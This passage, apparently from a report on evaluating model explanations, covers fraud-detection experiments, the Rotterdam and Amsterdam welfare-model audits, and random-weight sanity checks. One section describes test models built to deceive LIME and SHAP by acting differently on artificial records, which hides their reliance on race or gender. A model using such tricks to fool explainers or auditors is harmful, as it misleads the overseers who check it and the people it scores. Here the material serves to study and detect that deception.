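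Their example is a model that gives one input a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3. Researchers often treat such weights as the known answer and check whether an explanation puts the inputs in the right order or gives them the right signs. If the weights change to 0.5 and 0.3, the order and signs stay the same, so each explanation gets the same mark as before, even though the balance between the inputs has changed. Six common measures have this fault.

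*Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of card-fraud scores, using the weights of a logistic regression, a simple and readable model, as the known answer. For one fraudulent transaction, LIME's ten highest-ranked inputs included seven of the regression's top ten, and SHAP's included eight. When SHAP was applied to an autoencoder, only four matched, about as many as two random lists of ten would share, given 24 inputs in all. But the autoencoder is a different model and need not use the same inputs as the regression, so the low match doesn't show whether SHAP described it accurately.

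The objection is right about studies like this one and about answers that come from human judgement, but it is weaker against known answers that come from each model's own formula. When both inputs equal 1, the true contributions are 0.7 and 0.3 in one of Rawal's models and 0.5 and 0.3 in the other. A measure that compares sizes would penalise an explanation that gave the first input 0.7 in both models. Carmichael and Scheirer use such a measure, and they too reject treating regression weights as exact contributions for LIME and SHAP. Their approach works only where researchers can read the formula, which they can't do for most detectors in use.

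Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE that needs neither a known formula nor altered inputs. It takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and finds the real records most similar to the explained case on those inputs alone. The explanation scores high if the model's outputs for those records predict its output for the case.

The researchers tested AXE on ten models designed to deceive. Each model decided by race or gender when it received a realistic record, but behaved differently on the artificial copies that LIME or SHAP creates, so that the explanation would name a harmless input. This trick exploits the impossible records described earlier. AXE always scored the explanation that named race or gender higher than one that named a decoy. Two measures that alter inputs did less well, with one failing on three of the models and the other on seven.

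That is a successful known-answer test, since the researchers knew what each model relied on. But the decoys were easy to reject, because on their own they predicted the models' outputs only 68% to 77% of the time. AXE would do worse on the transfers, where the currency predicts the output perfectly, so an explanation naming only the currency would receive a perfect score.

Suppose the bank has a second detector that outputs the currency and ignores the country. Both detectors give the same output on every real transfer, so AXE can't distinguish them. SHAP with correlated filling can't either, since it gives country and currency 0.25 each for both detectors. SHAP with independent filling does distinguish them, giving 0.5 to the input each detector uses and 0 to the other. Rawal and colleagues want explanations that reveal differences inside models, but they also want to ignore how models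 behave on unrealistic records. No measure can do both for inputs that always move together, because the difference shows only on unrealistic records.

### How often fraud researchers test their explanations

A review by Zafar and Wu, cited in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026), found that over 80% of studies of explainable fraud detection use the detector's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations. This is a poor substitute, because high detection performance on the frauds from the business game did not necessarily go with good explanations, according to *explainable ERP fraud detection*, the code repository for a 2022 paper that used them.

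Uddin and Aziz tested their explanations on a public set of 590,540 card transactions. They measured how consistently SHAP ranked the inputs over 30 resamples of the data, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. TreeSHAP scored 0.99 on a model built from decision trees. Another version of SHAP scored 0.50 on an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. A low score is a clear warning that an analyst could get a different reason for the same alert by rerunning the software. It is weaker evidence of a sound explanation when the score is high, because a method that repeated the same false ranking every time would score 1.

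They also tested faithfulness by measuring how much of the model's output the highest-ranked inputs accounted for. For the LSTM, the top five did hardly better than randomly chosen inputs. Two versions of SHAP produced rankings for the LSTM with a correlation of only 0.49. Nobody wrote the LSTM's formula, so there is no known answer against which to check the two rankings.

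## Fraud analysts given real, random and irrelevant explanations

A retailer eventually finds out which transactions were fraudulent, so researchers can test whether explanations of a fraud model's scores help analysts, even when nobody can read the model's formula. Researchers ran two such experiments, in 2021 and 2024, with the same three professional analysts and the same online retailer's fraud model. In the first, the analysts seemed to decide more accurately with the model's score and an explanation than with the score alone. In the second, explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and meaningless explanations did about as well as real ones.

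### The 2021 experiment

The retailer's software approved most transactions with low risk scores, declined those with high scores and left the uncertain ones in between to the analysts. For *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues selected cases from this middle band so that half were fraudulent. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

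The analysts first judged 200 transactions from the order and payment details alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a feature-attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six inputs, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green.

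| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest transactions declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

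The analysts were about as accurate as a coin toss when they saw only the score. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate when they saw neither a score nor an explanation.

The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than two of their six inputs, and LIME named the same input in almost 90% of its explanations. Yet the analysts' accuracy was similar with all three methods. Perhaps the analysts were responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no placebo explanations.

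### What changed in the 2024 experiment

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, a team that included several of the 2021 researchers, tried to make the task more like the analysts' real work. They kept the fraud rate at its natural level of about 15%, used 500 transactions in each condition, and let the analysts escalate a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they could in their jobs. The analysts had not seen any of the transactions before.

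The team also added two placebo conditions. In one, the explanation listed inputs picked at random. In the other, it listed facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp, the last two digits of the IP address, or whether the amount contained a 4. Each irrelevant fact was randomly colored red or green.

The last big change was to measure errors in money. Accuracy counts a missed fraud of $2,000 and a blocked sale of $10 as equal errors, though the first costs a retailer far more. The team used percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

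The calculation needs a value for each outcome. The team estimated that an honest customer's future business is worth three times the current transaction, so approving an honest transaction brings in four times its value. A customer whose payment the analyst wrongly declines has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, which makes the expected loss 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value. Approving a fraud costs three times the value, to cover the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Therefore

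percent dollar regret = 100 × (0.8 × honest value declined + 3 × fraudulent value approved) / (4 × all honest value)

Suppose an analyst handles three transactions.

| Transaction | Decision | Possible revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, honest | Approved | $400 | $0 |
| $50, honest | Declined | $200 | $40 |
| $20, fraudulent | Approved | $0 | $60 |

The regret is 100 × 100 / 600, or 16.7%. Correcting either mistake would raise the analyst's accuracy from one in three to two in three. But catching the fraud would lower the regret to 6.7%, while approving the honest $50 payment would lower it only to 10%.

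Amarasinghe and colleagues chose these weights after the experiment, using the retailer's records and the analysts' advice. They could have picked weights that suited a conclusion, but they also tried a range of other values, and no combination produced a significant difference between conditions. They counted every escalated transaction as correctly decided and added ten minutes to its decision time.

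### Real explanations did no better than placebos

| Information shown | Percent dollar regret (lower is better) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
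| With LIME | 11.6 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | 9.0 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

None of the differences in regret was statistically significant. The score made the analysts more accurate mainly because they turned away fewer honest customers. Those errors cost relatively little, so regret barely changed. Real explanations did not significantly change accuracy or the share of transactions escalated.

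Decisions took about 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP explanations and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. Both differences were significant, but LIME's was not. These averages include ten minutes added for each escalation. Without that added time, decisions took about 38 seconds with the score alone, 42 to 49 with a real explanation and 49 to 53 with a placebo. The unadjusted average was lower with random explanations than with TreeSHAP only because analysts escalated less often, so the adjusted times don't support Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that the analysts had by then learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

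The experiment therefore found no evidence that these explanations helped this team, but it did not test whether they were faithful. TreeSHAP, which is exact for models of this kind, may have described the model correctly without helping the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, in which case the explanations would tell them little new. Most of the transactions the analysts saw were also hard for the model to classify, and a faithful explanation of an uncertain score may list only weak evidence for and against fraud.

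Other kinds of help may work better than model explanations. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which people matched documents, a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Highlights from general-purpose methods, including SHAP, made participants more confident but worsened their decisions. Their decisions improved when the highlights showed passages that the two documents had in common, which is useful information about the task but doesn't explain the model.

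### Why the two experiments disagreed

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the design of the experiments, especially the fraud rate and the use of accuracy. An analyst who approves everything is right 50% of the time when half the cases are fraudulent, but 85% of the time at the natural fraud rate. Accuracy is a poor measure of the real analysts' work because they scored below 85% in every condition.

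But the new measure alone would not have reversed the 2021 result. Applying the 2021 error rates to a sample with 15% fraud, and treating every transaction as equal in value, gives a regret of about 13.8% with the score alone and 11.5% to 12.4% with explanations, so explanations would still have appeared to help. They looked helpful in 2021 because analysts performed very poorly with the score alone. Analysts caught 25% of frauds and declined 19.6% of honest transactions that year, compared with 49.3% and 12% in 2024.

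The artificial fraud rate may have contributed to that result. Analysts who expect about one fraud in seven will approve too many transactions when half are fraudulent. But this would have affected every condition in 2021, so it doesn't explain why the analysts did worse with the score than without it. Chance could explain it, because they judged only 200 transactions with the score alone, and the drop in accuracy from the data-only condition would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

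### Three analysts in a fixed order

The 2024 experiment had more transactions but was still too small to measure losses precisely. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, and the cost of missing them makes up most of the regret. Each regret figure has a 95% margin of about ±2 points, by a rough calculation from the published error rates that again treats all transactions as equal in value. The true margin is wider because some transactions are worth far more than others. An explanation that lowered the regret from 8.9% to 7% would prevent a fifth of the losses, but an experiment of this size would probably not detect that improvement.

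The ranking of the explanations is equally uncertain. LIME has the worst regret in the table, but if all transactions had the same value, its error rates would give a regret of about 10%, compared with about 11% for the irrelevant facts. A few expensive frauds probably account for LIME's ranking. For decision times, Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated that they had about a 70% chance of detecting a slowdown as large as the one they observed. They did not publish an equivalent figure for regret.

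With only three analysts, the team could not give different people different conditions. They assigned transactions to conditions at random and had every analyst work through the same stages, starting with the data alone, then adding the score, then the explanations. TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last. Practice may account for part of the time that the score appeared to save, but it can't easily account for the slowdown with explanations, because it should have made the later stages faster. The order may also have affected approvals. Analysts approved 80.8% of transactions with the score alone and over 85% with either placebo, perhaps because they became more lenient or tired as the experiment went on.

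Statistical models that allowed for differences between the three analysts gave the same results for speed. The three were the only analysts available for this work at the retailer, so the experiment describes that team fairly well. It can't show how much other analysts would vary, or whether beginners would benefit more.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, addressed two of these weaknesses. They recruited 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, and randomised which explanation each person saw for each case. The participants made 3,735 decisions about fraud, credit, income and maternal health, with either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley scores, which differed in how they filled in missing inputs.

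No version of the explanations significantly improved accuracy. Three versions, including the one that fills in missing inputs from correlations, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Participants found explanations clearest when the software filled in each missing input independently. Most participants were not fraud professionals. The study also had no placebo, so it can't show whether the extra confidence came from the content of the explanations. Still, its results make it less likely that the 2024 result was peculiar to that study's three participants or the order of its conditions.

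### What favourable ratings can show

The analysts in the 2024 experiment felt that the explanations helped. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, and they rated the available information more highly when they had these explanations. With placebos, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information lower than when they had no explanation. So they could tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but they did not make better decisions with the sensible ones.

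In interviews, one analyst said that explanations could point to details worth checking, but their value depended on whether they regularly made sense. Another said it was faster to ignore explanations that made no sense. The third read and double-checked the explanations, and expected to work faster after coming to trust them. They wanted to know how often an explanation had been accurate before and how it compared with their team's past decisions. They also suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so that the most important details appeared together.

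Many evaluations only collect ratings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (Lodhi, July 2026) reported that five professionals with experience in banking audit and compliance gave SHAP explanations of 20 flagged transactions an average rating of 4.3 out of 5. They said the explanations gave them wording they could use in audit findings. The study had no comparison group and did not record any decisions, but Lodhi concludes that explanations "measurably improve auditor confidence and decision quality".

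The ratings are reasonable evidence that auditors can read the explanations and would like to have them. They are also some evidence that the explanations were not obvious nonsense, since the retailer's analysts gave nonsense lower ratings. They can't show that auditors would make better decisions, or that SHAP had described the detector correctly. With little extra work, Lodhi could have measured decision quality directly by asking the auditors to find the false alarms among the 20 flagged transactions, with and without explanations. The transactions were synthetic, so the right answers were known, and at the detector's reported precision about two of the 20 would have been false alarms.

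In studies that measure both, people's ratings of explanations often don't match the explanations' effect on their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of a scheduling tool's advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found generally favourable ratings for explanations that highlight parts of a scan. In one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% accurate with the software's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and an explanation. Of the decisions they changed because of an explanation,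 31% became wrong.

### Placebo explanations in other studies

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. Few studies of automated systems have used one, although it can change how a result is interpreted. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. They made better decisions when software highlighted the words that LIME scored as important, and also when it highlighted words at random. Without the random highlights, the improvement would have seemed to come from LIME's choice of words.

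Random explanations are an imperfect placebo because they can occasionally be relevant by luck. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a stricter procedure. The researchers shuffled the links between inputs and their scores, then had experts check that no result matched a rare but plausible case. The doctors who received these explanations did not know they were false.

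In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to judge how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use would be. Accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the explanation for that week and 45.8% with one for another week, and these differences were not significant. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. Because the judges were language models, the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

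In a separate test, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the forecasting model's inputs and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of the bad forecasts without a written explanation and 15% with one. The explanations described how the model had used the corrupted inputs, so even an accurate explanation can make a bad output look reasonable.

Explanations sometimes help because of what they contain. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim American Social Security benefits. After each practice question, one group received the reason for the right answer, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received a placebo stating only that the chosen age gave the most benefits, and a third received no explanation. In a test without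 explanations, the average error was 2.52 years for the group given reasons, 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the third group.

The group given reasons did significantly better than the placebo group, but both were equally satisfied with the software that had advised them, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the benefit. These explanations could also more easily help than the ones in the fraud experiments, because the researchers wrote them to teach beginners a rule they could apply to the next question. LIME and SHAP gave experienced analysts a list of the inputs behind a single score.

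## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, run with changed inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a statistical model to estimate how likely each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients was to be breaking the benefit rules, and it selected those with the highest scores for investigation. Few recipients knew that the city was scoring them. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports eventually obtained the model, ran it on altered records and found that being young, being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. These tests could not show whether people in those groups broke the rules more often than anyone else.

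### What outsiders knew before

The consultancy Accenture built the first version of the model and promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in 2017, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article that Lighthouse Reports produced with WIRED. The city took over development in 2018. In 2021 Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, insisted that neither the inputs nor the output was biased.

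Outsiders had little evidence to challenge these statements. In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model. Its summary, *gekleurde technologie*, reports that nobody could trace the ethical choices behind the model. Recipients could not find out what part the model had played in their selection. The office also warned that low literacy might act as a proxy, an input that carries information about some other characteristic, and so lead to biased results, but it had not run the model to check. Lighthouse Reports had the source code by then but not the training data, so it could do only a partial audit, as *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* explains.

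The journalists sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to share its code. It later shared the model file too. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead, but the file behind the charts accidentally included the data. The journalists now had records of 12,707 people the city had previously investigated, without their names or the results of the investigations.

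### From 315 inputs to one score

The model received 315 inputs about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, past relationships and 54 assessments by caseworkers. It was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Each tree applied up to nine checks, such as whether the person was a woman, with each result determining the next check, and then assigned a number. The model combined these numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

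A list of the most important inputs is little help in understanding what such a model does. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the city's list, on which age has an importance of 100 and sex 9.90. These figures measure how much the trees used each input, but not whether being a woman raised or lowered the score. It could raise some women's scores and lower others', because a tree may use data about children for women and data about finances for men.

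The journalists therefore ran the model on the real records and set a cutoff to select the highest 10% of scores, as the city's code had done. They then compared groups, for example by counting the men and the women above the cutoff. This shows which group scores higher, but the groups may also differ in age, language and much else.

To isolate one attribute, they made two copies of all the records. In one copy they made everyone a man, and in the other they made everyone a woman. They left the other inputs alone and scored both copies. For each person,

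effect of sex = score(woman, other inputs) − score(man, same other inputs)

Averaging this over everyone gives the model's average response to sex. The table compares the two methods. A dash means the published account gives no figure.

| Attribute | Comparing groups of real people | Changing the attribute in everyone's record |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
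| Being a parent | Almost 17% above the line | 10.9% above the line, with one child |
| Not having met the Dutch-language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be above the line | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Poor Dutch on all the proficiency inputs | – | About 2.2 times as likely |
| Financial problems | About 17% above the line | – |
| Age | Younger people scored higher | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559 |

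Being a parent explains only a small part of parents' higher scores. About 17% of parents had a score that 10% of all the people exceeded, but changing the input so that everyone had one child raised the overall share only to 10.9%. Most of the difference came from other inputs that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. For sex, the other inputs pushed scores in the opposite direction and masked part of its effect.

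The journalists repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones, in case the model behaved unusually on the people it had been trained on. Most results were similar, but men were now slightly more likely than women to be above the line, so the comparison between groups had depended on who was in the data. Changing only the sex in a record from male to female still raised its score.

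### Turning a typical man into Sara

Lighthouse Reports also changed several attributes at once to build profiles informed by interviews with recipients. One profile, "Sara", is a single mother with money problems. The journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man and estimated his place in a ranking of 30,000 recipients, where anyone above 27,000 risked investigation.

| Change, added to those before it | Estimated place |
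|---|---|
| Typical man | 16,815 |
| Made a woman | 21,357 |
| Given two children | 23,491 |
| Made single after a long relationship | 26,758 |
| Given trouble paying bills | 28,717 |

A similar series of changes moved the same man to 28,746. They turned him into "Yusef", an Arabic speaker who speaks no Dutch, shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and has a caseworker who doubts he will find work.

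Trouble with bills changed the man's score slightly more than becoming a woman did, even though it moved him only 1,959 places in the ranking, compared with 4,542. The journalists did not have the city's real ranking, so they drew 30,000 random scores from a bell curve with the average and spread that Rotterdam had given them. Scores on such a curve crowd together in the middle and thin out towards the top. The 4,542 places, near the middle, correspond to about 0.41 standard deviations, and the last 1,959 places to about 0.48. The effect of each change could also differ if the journalists had made the changes in another order.

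When every record was changed to describe a migrant mother, the model put more than 26% of people above the cutoff, over five times the share when every record was changed to describe a single Dutch man. This gap is not typical of the difference between two recipients, because the journalists built the profiles from attributes they already knew raised the score and compared them with their opposites.

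### People who could not exist

Changing one input while holding the rest fixed can produce an impossible record. One of Rotterdam's inputs recorded whether someone was a parent, and another recorded the number of children. Changing only the first creates a parent with no children, and the model's score for that record is no evidence of how it treats real parents. Nine yes-or-no inputs recorded the district of residence, so changing one could place a person in two districts at once.

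Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 dependencies between inputs in the code and data, and changed the linked inputs together. To test parenthood, it made one copy of the records in which everyone had no children, another in which everyone had one child, and so on. The comparison is realistic, but the result is the combined effect of several inputs.

Some of the altered profiles were still very unusual, such as those of parents over 60 with a young child. Age is especially awkward to change. For example, changing a mother's age from 50 to 28 when she has a 25-year-old child would imply that she gave birth at three.

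Some changed inputs describe people who could exist but were rare in the training data. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The model therefore learned about young people from very few examples, and its high scores for them may have had little basis. But the city applied those scores to real young people, so testing the scores was reasonable.

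### Inputs that stand in for others

Ethnicity and place of birth were not among the 315 inputs, so no test could change them directly. But about 20 inputs concerned language, which in Rotterdam is closely associated with migrant background. If only one of these inputs is changed, the others still contain much of the same information, as with correlated inputs in attribution scores. This is why the effect of poor Dutch grew to about 2.2 times when the journalists changed all the proficiency inputs together.

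Removing an input has the same weakness. According to van Schie and colleagues, the city removed sex, the language requirement and spoken Dutch from its list in 2021. It kept the number of children and the mother's age at the birth of her first child. A model could partly infer a person's sex from that age, because it describes only mothers. Women might then still receive higher scores, even though there would be no sex input left to switch. Lighthouse Reports tested a version that still included sex and language, so its results don't show how much the removals achieved.

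A stricter test would also change whatever the sensitive attribute influences. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a method that uses estimates of causal relations and requires the outcome to stay the same after these changes. This is harder than editing a file, because somebody has to decide, for example, how a person's language skills would have differed with another background.

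### What a higher score does not show

The tests changed only the model's inputs. They are strong evidence that this version of the model responded to sex, but no evidence that being a woman makes someone more likely to break the rules.

The model could have learned a false association from the way the city chose its earlier cases. Suppose 20% of both men and women break a rule. The city checks men at random and women only after tips from neighbours, half of which prove correct. Its records will show violations by 20% of the men it checked and 50% of the women, and a model trained on them will give women higher scores. Rotterdam mixed random checks with tips and checks on particular groups, but it did not disclose how it selected each person. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. The records also used the same label for honest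 mistakes and deliberate fraud.

The tests also don't show who was investigated. The journalists set their cutoff using the training data, where scores were higher than among recipients in general. With an approximate cutoff for all recipients, the share of migrant-mother records above it rose from 26% to nearly 50%. The city also continued to select some people by other methods.

The journalists concluded more broadly that the model discriminated by ethnicity and sex and treated vulnerability as suspicious. Unequal treatment by sex and language is well established, because scores changed when only those inputs did. Whether this is discrimination also depends on the legal standard. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin, and under that standard the tests are enough to show discrimination. Showing that the model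 was wrong more often about migrants would require the results of the investigations, which Rotterdam withheld.

The claim about vulnerability is less secure in its details. The software converted any comment to 1 and a blank field to 0, so when Yusef's caseworker wrote that he "shows no desire to achieve results", praise would have had the same effect on his score. A reader will probably assume that the harsh comment raised the score, but that explanation, though plausible, is not faithful to how the model worked. In the tests of the migrant profile, leaving fields such as "attitude" blank raised the score slightly.

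### Accuracy and the city's reply

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of selected people who had broken a rule, the model would raise it from about 21% under random selection to 32%. Of 1,000 people selected, roughly 680 would have done nothing wrong, instead of 790. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing". The 50% figure suggests the model was better than random guessing, but still a weak basis for choosing whom to investigate.

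The city accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had produced similar results. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, and it had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model. The city last used the model in 2021, although some later accounts credit the journalists with ending it. In 2023, the city paused development of a successor. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) shows that the city had planned to train the successor only on people selected at random, to keep out the bias of earlier selection methods.

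The city disputed that a high score led to a fraud investigation. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), its written answers to a councillor, it stated that a high score led to a periodic review with an income adviser, and that fraud investigations always began with a specific tip or signal. The reviewers did not know how a person had been selected. Lighthouse Reports, however, described home visits in which investigators counted toothbrushes, and people who lost benefits over small errors. The tests of the model can't settle this disagreement, because they cover only the scores and not what happened to people afterwards.

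### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city wanted it to pick out new welfare applications that needed investigation, flag fewer people than caseworkers did and find more real problems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts and welfare recipients, and how the recipients' council opposed the project. The developers used only 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier applications, and left out sex, nationality and age. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

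Amsterdam's model never received a person's nationality, so switching it could not change the score. The first version was still biased. The city had run it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and asked investigators to check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these error rates for the first version in its published account.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
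|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly.

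The developers reweighted the training data and retrained the model. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the opposite cases. Before the change, the model had wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones. Afterwards, the two rates were almost equal. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for it.

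The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The first version had wrongly flagged men more often. The model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

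The extra investigations were probably due to the threshold of 0.56 being too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold could have fixed the problem.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The pilot involved different applicants from the earlier check, and the city admitted that investigators were partly subjective in judging which cases needed investigation. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in ten even if the model treated the sexes alike. The reversal is therefore better evidence that the earlier check could not guarantee fair results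 in use than that the model had a stable bias against women.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen the applications. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

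## Explanations found in networks with random weights

Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's model by changing its inputs. Researchers who run a neural network on their own computers can also replace what it has learned with random numbers. A neural network is a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The lists that the layers produce for an input are the network's activations. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. A network with fresh random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a null system for any method meant to find learned mechanisms.

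Several popular methods have failed tests of this kind. These failures need careful interpretation because a random network still passes on a lot of information about its input, and some of the explanations that seem false accurately describe that information.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The best-known null system in this field is a dead salmon. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes putting the fish in a brain scanner, showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asking it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and software tests whether the signal in each voxel changes while a photograph is shown. The team used a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real response passes by chance one time in a thousand.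 The software reported a cluster of active voxels measuring 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller cluster in its spinal column.

A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them would pass that threshold by chance. A multiple-comparison correction requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05 / 130,000, or about 0.0000004. Bennett and colleagues applied two less strict corrections, and neither left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%.

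Every major software package already included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. Of 260 relevant studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008, 193 applied one, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers did. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a Scientific American blog post, credits it with changing how people think about corrections in brain imaging.

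### Saliency maps that outlast the network

A saliency map is a feature attribution for a picture that colours each pixel according to how much it contributed to the network's output. Researchers had often judged these maps by eye, and a map that traced the outline of a bird looked like a good explanation of why a network had answered "bird".

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared saliency maps for trained networks with maps for the same networks after randomising their weights. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked backwards until no learned weights remained. In a separate test they randomised each layer on its own and left the others as trained. A map that describes what the network learned should change a great deal when the learned weights are gone.

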